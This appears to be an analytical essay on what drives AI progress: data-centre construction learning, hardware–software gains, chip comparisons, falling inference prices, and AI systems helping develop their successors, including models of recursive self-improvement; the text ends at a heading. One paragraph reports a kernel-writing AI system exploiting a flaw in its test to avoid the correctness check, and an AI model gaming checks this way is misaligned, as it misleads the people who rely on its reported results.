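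This is only weak evidence of an experience curve. The five months are the gap between what planners assumed and what happened, and the planners may have been too cautious. Meta built the fastest site, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's. SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company, which suggests that builders can copy a good method without much experience.

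Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images and permits, and by default assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. If crews learned to install racks faster, this assumption could hide the improvement.

Cost per megawatt shows no clear decline either. The table divides published cost estimates by power capacity. The New Carlisle figures come from Epoch AI, and the estimate for a five-gigawatt site comes from Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*.

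| Site | Cost ($ billion) | Power (megawatts) | Cost per megawatt ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025, hardware only | 7 | 300 | 23 |
| Leading system in 2030, hardware only (projection) | 200 | 9,000 | 22 |
| Five-gigawatt site (estimate) | 150 | 5,000 | 30 |
| New Carlisle, Amazon's site for Anthropic | 35 | 1,100 | 32 |

The growth rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* imply that hardware cost per megawatt fell by only about 5% a year. But computing hardware makes up much of the total, so these figures would change little even if builders had learned to construct the rest more cheaply. Cost per unit of computing has fallen much faster because a megawatt now supports far more computing.

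### Negative learning and modular construction

Large construction projects do not always get cheaper with experience. Nuclear power is the standard example. Studies of French and American plants have found that later reactors often cost more per unit of capacity than earlier ones. Economists call this negative learning, and it means the exponent b in Wright's formula is below zero. At b = −0.15, for example, cost rises by 11% with each doubling of cumulative output. Negative learning can happen when each project is larger and more complex than the last, so that crews seldom repeat the same work.

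AI data centres have some of the same features. Each record site is larger than the one before, and new chips need new cooling and power systems. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that AI developers once had to rent only a few chips, then buy tens of thousands, and now have to build new data centres and expand chip factories. Each stage takes longer to plan and complete than the last, even if builders become more skilled.

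The main reply is that a data centre consists of many similar parts, whereas a reactor is a single large unit. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's blog post, describes factory-built modules of about one megawatt each, which contain racks, power and cooling and can be running within three months. A gigawatt site would need about a thousand of them, which is ten doublings of cumulative output. At a 20% learning rate, assembling the last module would cost about a tenth as much as assembling the first. These savings would not apply to the chips, and Ambition Capital thinks that gigawatt sites will still need permanent buildings.

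Power supply is harder to standardise, and a site cannot open without power, however fast builders finish the halls. Many large sites depend on gas turbines, partly because developers can build gas plants fairly quickly, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Asterisk quotes an estimate of $3.5 billion for a one-gigawatt gas plant, about a tenth of what New Carlisle cost.

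Developers also need financing and local consent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI withdrew from an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, and that the Ohio town of Lordstown, where another site is under construction, has banned future data centres. Developers had announced nearly 600 American projects for 2026, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, but by April SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totalling about 10 gigawatts, to open that year.

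## How hardware, software and infrastructure gains combine

Chips, software and infrastructure have improved at different rates, and their combined effect depends on how much each needs the others. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) describes several links between hardware and software. Either can make a fixed task run faster without changes to the other, and their gains then multiply. But programmers often have to improve their software before they can use more hardware at once, so slow progress in one can hold back the other. Faster hardware can also speed up software research by letting researchers run more experiments.

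### Gains that multiply

If the gains are independent, the amount of AI work that a dollar buys is a product:

work per dollar = performance per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the work done per operation, so it doubles when researchers halve the number of operations a task needs. When quantities are multiplied together, their logarithmic growth rates add.

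Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, and Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 2.1. Suppose that operators also raise utilisation from 40% to 50% in a year, a factor of 1.25. Work per dollar then grows by

1.49 × 2.1 × 1.25 ≈ 3.9

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute 54% of the combined gain, chips 29% and utilisation 16%. Other estimates of algorithmic progress run from a factor of 1.3, for small budgets, to 2.8, so the combined gain could range from 2.4 to 5.2. The estimates for chips and algorithms also cover different years.

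Without the improvement in utilisation, work per dollar would grow 3.1-fold a year. The improvement raises that rate only once, to 3.9-fold, as any new source of learning would. The higher rate cannot last long, because three more years at the same pace would take utilisation to 98%, and growth would then fall back to 3.1-fold. For growth to keep accelerating, engineers would have to find another source of learning of the same size every year, which would raise the rate to 4.9-fold and then 6.1-fold.

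### Gains that depend on each other

Multiplying gains gives the wrong answer when a task has several parts and engineers speed up only some of them. Suppose that a calculation takes 100 seconds, of which the chip spends 80 computing and 20 moving data. If computation becomes ten times as fast and data movement does not improve, the task takes 8 + 20 = 28 seconds, so it is only 3.6 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

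speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Making computation another ten times faster would shorten the task from 28 seconds to 20.8, while doubling the speed of data movement instead would shorten it to 18.

If the chip can compute and move data at the same time, the task takes as long as the slower of the two. That is 80 seconds at first and 20 seconds after computation becomes ten times as fast. Speeding up computation further would not shorten the task, because moving the data still takes 20 seconds.

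On Nvidia's data-centre chips, memory bandwidth has grown by 23% a year and 16-bit computing speed by 62%. The table applies these rates to the 100-second task, with the two parts running one after the other.

| Year | Computing (seconds) | Moving data (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Yearly growth in overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 53% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 30% |

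Both parts improve at constant rates, but overall growth slows toward 23% a year because data movement takes up a growing share of the time. Steady gains that depend on each other therefore lead to slower growth, unless engineers find ways to speed up the slowest part.

Removing a bottleneck can also produce a sudden gain that is much larger than the improvement behind it. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, with the GB300, which has 288. It credits the 50% increase in memory with helping to raise throughput by up to 2.83 times on one large model. If the model's parameters took up 144 gigabytes on each chip, for example, the GB200 would have 48 gigabytes left for users' requests and the GB300 would have 144, or three times as much. Another 50% increase in memory would only double the remaining space.

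Electricity supply can limit how much computing a site can do. A company with enough chips to use 100 megawatts but only 60 megawatts of power would benefit from more energy-efficient chips, but not from cheaper ones. This is one reason chipmakers now advertise throughput per megawatt as well as performance per dollar.

### Installed chips and new purchases

Better software can reach users sooner than better hardware. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI and the economy affect each other, combines computing power and software efficiency into "effective compute". In the model, better software makes every installed chip more productive, while hardware improvements apply only to newly purchased chips.

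Suppose a company owns 100 units of computing power and is about to buy 50 more. Doubling the efficiency of its software would raise its effective compute from 150 to 300, while doubling the performance per dollar of the new chips would raise it to only 200.

Hardware gains come closer to matching software gains when companies buy chips quickly. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, 71% of the computing power sold from 2023 to 2025 was sold in 2025. If that year's chips had been twice as powerful for the same money, the total would have been 71% higher, while a doubling in software efficiency would have been equivalent to a 100% increase.

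The difference between hardware and software gains affects timing more than the long-run rate of growth. If spending and performance per dollar both grow steadily, the installed stock of computing power eventually grows at their combined rate. When hardware progress speeds up, the stock takes time to reflect the change because it still contains older chips. An equal speed-up in software affects the whole stock at once.

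Real software is less uniform than this. Nvidia expects further software work to improve Blackwell systems customers already own, but kernels written for Blackwell don't improve performance on Hopper chips. *GATE* also represents algorithmic progress as a single number that does not vary with the scale of computation, which its description lists as a limitation. Progress in the model comes from research spending, not cumulative output, so its results are not evidence for an experience curve.

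### Co-design

Co-design means adapting hardware and software to each other, and it can produce gains that appear only when both have changed. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Like the H100, the H800 doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers, but developers had mostly trained large models with 16-bit ones because lower precision can spoil the result. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how its engineers dealt with two sources of error:

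- **Range.** An 8-bit format has few distinct values, so programmers multiply each group of numbers by a scaling factor that makes the largest one fit. In a big group, one unusually large number can push most of the others close to zero. DeepSeek's engineers used a separate factor for every 128 activations (the model's intermediate results) and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters.
- **Addition.** The H800's Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits when they add up 8-bit products, so errors accumulate in long sums. The engineers moved the partial sums to the chip's ordinary circuits after every 128 products and continued adding there with 32-bit numbers.

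They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

The 8-bit circuits and this software would have been of little use to DeepSeek without each other. Together they could at most have doubled the speed, so an analyst who credited the chip and the programmers with a doubling each would wrongly count a fourfold gain. The actual gain was less than twofold because only the matrix multiplications became faster. If those had taken 60% of the time, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1.43 times.

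In its report, DeepSeek asked chip designers to build both solutions into future hardware. Nvidia had already announced that Blackwell would support scaling in small groups, so that feature cannot have come from DeepSeek's experience. Nvidia and other companies had published a standard for formats with this kind of scaling in 2023, and engineers at both Nvidia and DeepSeek could draw on it.

Nvidia co-designed the GPU, CPU and networking chips in its Vera Rubin rack for AI agents, which work on a task in many steps and reread a long record of what they have done. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit speeds are about 3.5 times the GB200's, but its 16-bit speed is only about 1.6 times as high, and it has no more memory capacity than the GB300. Ibarra and colleagues put its memory bandwidth at 2.8 times the GB300's. Owners therefore gain most with models that tolerate low precision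 and read a lot of data from memory for each calculation.

Some of Rubin's features depend on further work by programmers. The chip can store each parameter as a 3-bit code that refers to one of eight values in a small table. Each table serves 512 parameters, so the average is 3.125 bits per parameter, including the table. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this would take about a quarter less memory than a common 4-bit format. But the model's accuracy depends on how well programmers choose the eight values that each group of 512 parameters must share.

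Nvidia introduced hardware support for sparsity in model parameters with the A100 generation, but Ibarra and colleagues say that nobody used it because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's progress counts sparsity as a doubling of speed, but most users may never have obtained that speedup. Rubin can instead apply sparsity to activations while a model runs, without retraining, though Nvidia has published no data on the effect on accuracy.

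### Rubin against Blackwell

Published comparisons range from Rubin being 39% better than the GB300 to 67 times better. In a blog post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia reports that Rubin has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token (Koparkar, 2026). Nvidia took these measurements itself using SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, which replays recorded coding-agent sessions, and published them before SemiAnalysis had reviewed them.

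According to Asianet Newsable, SemiAnalysis estimates that Rubin would earn 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt each year than the strongest GB300 setup. These gains are much smaller than the gain in throughput per dollar, where SemiAnalysis found up to 67 times the throughput at one particular speed.

CoreWeave claimed ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt, using an older test with shorter requests. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's measurements, but they point out that its baseline was a GB200 with 2025 software. They recalculated the advantage over a GB300 with current software.

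| Rubin compared with | Measure | Tokens per second per user | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | Throughput per megawatt, older test | Up to 100 | About 2× | Ibarra and colleagues |
| GB300 | Throughput per megawatt, older test | About 200 | About 4× | Ibarra and colleagues |
| GB300 | Throughput per megawatt, older test | 300 | 5.4× | Ibarra and colleagues |
| GB200, 2025 software | Throughput per megawatt, older test | 150 | About 10× | CoreWeave |
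| GB300 | Throughput per megawatt, AgentX | 160 | Up to 30× | Nvidia |
| GB300 | Throughput per dollar, AgentX | 170 | Up to 67× | Asianet Newsable |
| GB300, strongest setup | Revenue per gigawatt, AgentX | – | 1.39× | Asianet Newsable |

The ratios vary so much mainly because a system cannot maximise total output and each user's speed at the same time. When a chip serves many users together, it reads the model's parameters from memory once for all of them, which raises total output but makes each user wait longer for the next token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

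A simple model shows how this affects comparisons. Suppose that producing one more token for each of B users takes L + c·B seconds. L is the fixed time for work such as reading parameters and starting kernels, and c is the extra time per user. Each user then receives v = 1/(L + c·B) tokens a second, and the system's total output is

B · v = (1 − L·v) / c

Output falls towards zero as v approaches 1/L, the system's top speed. If an old system has a top speed of 200 tokens a second and a new one halves both L and c, the new system is twice as fast in every respect, but its advantage in total output depends on the speed each user receives.

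| Tokens per second per user | Output of new system relative to old |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1× |
| 100 | 3× |
| 180 | 11× |
| 195 | 41× |

Nvidia's result looks like an example of this. ServeTheHome reports that the gains Nvidia presented at Hot Chips 2026 grew with the speed per user, from 10 times to as much as 30 times. None of Rubin's main hardware specifications improved by close to 30 times, so the GB300 was probably near its top speed on this task. Ibarra and colleagues' largest ratio also comes from the highest speed the GB300 could reach. The GB200 could not reach that speed. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, the GB200's tokens cost only about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's.

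Owners would not normally run a system at a speed where it produces almost nothing, so revenue grows much less than output at that speed. Suppose customers pay $1 for a million tokens at normal speed and $4 at high speed. In an hour, the old system can produce 100 million tokens at normal speed or 1 million at high speed, and the new one can produce 140 million or 30 million. The new system produces 30 times as many tokens at high speed, but both systems earn most at normal speed, so revenue rises from $100 to $140. SemiAnalysis's comparison with the strongest GB300 setup probably works similarly.

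The economic gain therefore depends on what customers will pay for speed. At $20 per million fast tokens, the new system in the example would earn $600 an hour, six times as much as the old one. The gain also depends on the type of work. Asianet Newsable mentions an estimate that Rubin more than doubles profit per gigawatt on "key agentic workloads". Nvidia reports that the GB300's throughput per megawatt is up to 15 times the H200's for one model on AgentX, 80 times for another, and 40 times on the older test.

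An experience curve fitted to such figures could have almost any slope. If cumulative output quadrupled between the two generations, a 39% gain would imply a learning rate of 15%, and a 30-fold gain would imply 82%.

### Counting software twice

Some comparisons between chips already include software gains. SemiAnalysis writes that Blackwell chips today can generate 30 times as many tokens a second as Hopper chips could a year ago. Software also improved during that year, so multiplying the 30 by the year's software gain counts that gain twice.

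Ibarra and colleagues' results show how large the error from counting software gains twice can be. At 200 tokens a second per user, Rubin's tokens cost about a fifth as much as a GB200's with 2025 software, but about a third as much as a GB200's with July 2026 software. Better software therefore cut the GB200's cost per token by a factor of about 1.7. Changing from a GB200 with the old software to Rubin gives a gain of 3 × 1.7, or about 5. Multiplying the 5 by 1.7 again would give more than 8.

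A comparison of chips also needs a precise date, because software updates can quickly change the result. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on one measure of performance per dollar in August 2026. Updates to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, changed the ranking within a week.

### The price of a fixed capability

The price of a fixed result, such as a given score on a benchmark, reflects all three kinds of progress without requiring an analyst to separate them:

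price = markup × operations needed / (performance per dollar × utilisation)

Performance per dollar here has to include the cost of power and buildings as well as chips. The markup is the price divided by the cost.

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and co-authors, estimated a much slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. Its data cover the cost of running whole benchmarks, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but needs five times as many tokens, running the benchmark costs half as much.

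To estimate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and co-authors looked only at open models, which many companies can sell in competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3-fold a year. This figure also includes gains from better software for running the models, so it can be compared with the similar factor of 2.6 that algorithms and utilisation contribute together in the earlier example. However, that example uses an estimate for training, and the costs of training and running models may fall at different rates.

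Price per completed task is a better measure still, because it accounts for failures. If attempts are independent and checking the results is free, this price equals the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $2.50 per completed task, while one that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $4. Better reliability can therefore lower the price per completed task even if token prices don't fall.

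Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. both measured how prices changed over time. Neither fitted an experience curve to the cumulative number of tokens served, which would be a natural measure of experience in running models. If that total grew fivefold a year, a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in price would imply a learning rate of 50–63%, far above the classic 20%. For a 20% learning rate to explain even the fivefold fall, cumulative tokens would have to grow about 150-fold a year. Lower prices also lead people to use more tokens, so such a fit would be open to Nordhaus's objection.

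Tokens are also an unstable unit of experience. According to OpenRouter figures cited by Nvidia, the average prompt became about four times as long, and an agent's request used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. OpenRouter gives developers access to many models. In AgentX, a system could in theory reuse earlier processing for 99.2% of the input in a typical request. Counting these repeated tokens would make measured experience grow quickly even though the provider had processed little new text.

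To test for learning, researchers would need each provider's production costs and the number of tokens it had processed since it began, with repeated input counted separately. They would also need to know which chips and software versions it used, to compare costs on the same equipment. As with wartime production, the most informative cases would be those where output changed for reasons unrelated to cost, for example because a competitor withdrew a popular model.

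## AI systems that help to build their successors

A learning curve describes people getting better at their work, as when a manufacturer improves at making chips or programmers improve at tuning kernels. AI systems can now do some of this work, so they can help to develop their successors. This is one of the four routes to acceleration, and it works mainly through u, the contribution of better designs. A more capable system could raise u even if cumulative output grew no faster than before.

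### Computers that design chips

Engineers laid out the first commercial microprocessor, a 1971 chip with 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. At a minute per transistor, that would take about 38 hours. At the same speed, one person would need 350 working years to lay out the 42 million transistors of a Pentium 4, and 1.7 million working years for the 208 billion of a B200. Design software made these later chips possible. An engineer describes what a circuit should do, and a program works out the logic gates and the wiring. The program runs on computers that contain the previous generation of chips, so improvements in chips help engineers to design the next generation.

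Computers have helped to design their successors for decades, but this feedback did not make chips improve faster and faster. Transistor density grew at a steady rate even though the number of researchers kept rising. Growth would probably have slowed without design software, but the problems became harder at least as quickly as the tools improved. Progress accelerates only if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh these diminishing returns.

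### Chip layouts, kernels and lithography

Google's AlphaChip places the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. It learns by trial and error, scoring each layout on how long and how crowded its wires are. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to match or beat layouts that take engineers months. In 2024 Google reported that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the v6e. The wires were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in layouts by Google's engineers.

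Other researchers dispute that the method is better than older ones. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and found in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the program on earlier chips, and had used much less computing power than Google had. If they are right, AlphaChip benefits from experience with earlier chips, much as human designers do. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the TPU layouts are secret. Even on Google's figures, the direct gain is small compared with the chips' overall speed increase of about 60% a year, and saving engineers' time may be more valuable.

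AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google reported that one result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing power. Another result made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, by Amdahl's law. Performance per dollar improves by 1% in nine days at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year.

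Claims about AI-written kernels need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said that its new system wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary ones. Users soon found that some of these kernels were slow, and the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test to avoid the check for correct answers. Writing kernels suits AI because the results can be tested automatically, but an AI can also exploit flaws in the test.

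Chips can help make their successors without AI. Light blurs the finest features of a photomask, so computers have to calculate a distorted pattern that will print correctly. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software ran this calculation up to 40 times as fast on GPUs as on CPUs, and that a mask that used to take two weeks could be ready overnight. But an AI chip takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy, so saving two weeks would shorten the process by less than 2%.

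### The laboratories' own measures

Most of the evidence on the use of AI in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Its 2025 models did better 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

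Writing eight times as much code can produce a much smaller gain in progress if the rest of the work does not speed up too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes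 that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. The index measures who does the work, and a laboratory could hand most of its work to AI without getting results much sooner.

OpenAI's published figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from its September report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the rise came after late July, and Willison guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Heavy spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not measure output.

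When surveyed in spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are not very good at judging changes in their own productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

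In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR made its own assessment between mid-August and late October, using the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main results, published in November. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

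The two findings are compatible. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level, which is less than a doubling. METR's estimate is the best available because it comes from outside the company and measures progress instead of effort. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to readers, so the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

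Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant. Company co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarised METR as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further.

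### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

A one-off gain in research speed raises the rate of improvement once. Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research institute in Oxford, analyses the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research on AI software and the amount of hardware is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software and Z the total research ever done. The return to research, ρ (rho), is the number of times A doubles when Z doubles, so A is proportional to Z^ρ. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research therefore proceeds at a rate proportional to A:

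dZ/dt = k · Z^ρ

This is the equation for how lower prices raise sales, with ρ in place of bε. Growth is faster than exponential if ρ is above 1 and gradually slows if ρ is below 1.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/ρ) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/ρ)/2 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

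| Return to research (ρ) | Research needed, relative to previous doubling | Time needed, relative to previous doubling | Length of fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 1.35× | 100 days |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 30 days |
| 2 | 1.4× | 0.71× | 8 days |
| 3 | 1.3× | 0.63× | 5 days |

Progress can be fast even without a self-sustaining loop. At ρ = 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. At ρ = 3, efficiency would become infinite in less than three months. Software efficiency on any given hardware must have some limit, so ρ has to fall below 1 before then, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

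### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate ρ today by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of human research. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

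Forethought adjusts these figures upwards because they leave out improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier systems lacked. Including either might double the estimate. Forethought's best guess is that ρ is between 1 and 4. It then lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power each year when they made the historical gains, while hardware stays fixed in the model.

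The threshold is in the middle of the final range, so we can't conclude much from the range about whether the loop would sustain itself. The adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements, and they are larger than the differences between most of the original estimates. The number of researchers in a field is a rough measure of research effort, since their average ability may have changed.

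Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has been about 3,360-fold for large budgets but only 20-fold for small ones, which is a reason to prefer the lower end. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is little more than a third of the first. If fixed hardware reduced returns in the same proportion, a ρ of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5. Forethought acknowledges that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale, and that they could not keep doing so if the scale stopped growing. But the small-budget figure is probably too pessimistic for laboratories that already own enormous clusters.

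### Software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought's researchers distinguish three loops by what the AI improves.

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms, which can run on chips that already exist. This loop has the shortest delay, although training a new model can still take months.
- **Chip design.** AI designs better chips. Factories then have to make them, and operators have to install them, before the improved hardware can help with further research.
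- **Chip production.** AI and robots make more chips, which requires new factories and equipment. This loop has the longest delay.

Hardware has historically had much higher returns to research than software. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for GPUs from 2006 to 2022, though it thinks they may be somewhat too high. The GPU estimate is close to the exponent of about 5 that the research behind Moore's law implies for transistor density.

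A loop with a long delay is slow even if its returns are high. With two and a half years between the start of a chip's design and its use in data centres, the chip-design loop could complete only four cycles in ten years, while a three-month software loop would complete 40. AI that shortened design from a year to a week would help, but manufacturing and installation would still take most of the remaining time.

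The loops can also strengthen each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could alone. In one simulation, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years, though that date depends on the model's assumption that automation arrives on schedule.

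### Experiments need computing power

The model of a software loop assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If researchers are already waiting for chips, adding more researchers will achieve little.

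The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose research output is proportional to (AI labour)^s · (experiments)^(1−s), and the number of experiments is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies output by only 2^s, and the loop sustains itself only if ρ·s is above 1. If s is one third, ρ must be above 3, which is outside Forethought's range for fixed hardware.

Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency doubles and each experiment needs half as much computing power, they can run twice as many. The number of experiments then grows as fast as AI labour, and the threshold returns to ρ = 1. Researchers can also learn from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

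The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can replace large ones. They probably can for kernels, which programmers can test in seconds. They work less well for algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past progress to such algorithms. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily laboratories can substitute labour for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

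Training time is a separate delay. If every new system needs a two-month training run, each cycle of the loop takes at least two months. Laboratories could use part of each improvement to shorten training runs. For example, they could use a 30-fold gain in efficiency to cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model.

### Whether the loops are strong enough

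In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists estimate how strong the software loop is now, while people still do much of the research. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is 1. For the last quantity they use 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The product is above 1 if the middle quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point has to make research about 15% more productive.

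To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and his co-authors start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over that range, the gain would be 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but seem to be getting stronger.

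The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. One cited estimate puts algorithmic progress across all stages of development at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But if staff had become only twice as productive, the gain would be 4% per point, below both thresholds. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold since coding agents became common, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

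By October 2026, some Anthropic employees were claiming in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. A gain of 15% per point over 16 points would be only about ninefold, but these answers do not show that the company has passed the threshold. They are the highest answers in an informal poll, they concern a newer model that presumably scores more points, and METR measured a much smaller speed-up in actual progress.

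An acceleration could also begin and then fade. A research note by two of the paper's authors, published by METR (2026), lists shortages of data, experiments and computing power among the possible causes, but treats none as certain enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as laboratories add agents, more of the agents' work will be wasted or repeated, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

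AI may also be best at improving the parts of the process with the least room for improvement. For example, a kernel cannot use more than 100% of the hardware's capacity, and by Amdahl's law the steps that AI cannot speed up would soon take most of the time. New architectures and training methods have no such obvious limit, but testing them takes longer and costs more, so AI systems get fewer chances to learn what works.

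## Whether the acceleration since 2024 fits the explanation

Accumulated experience explains the recent speed-up in AI only if four premises are true:

- AI progress has accelerated.
- The relevant experience grew faster beforehand, or each unit of it taught producers more.
- That experience carried over from one hardware generation to the next.
- It made AI systems more capable, and did not only make chips cheaper.

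### How much progress has accelerated

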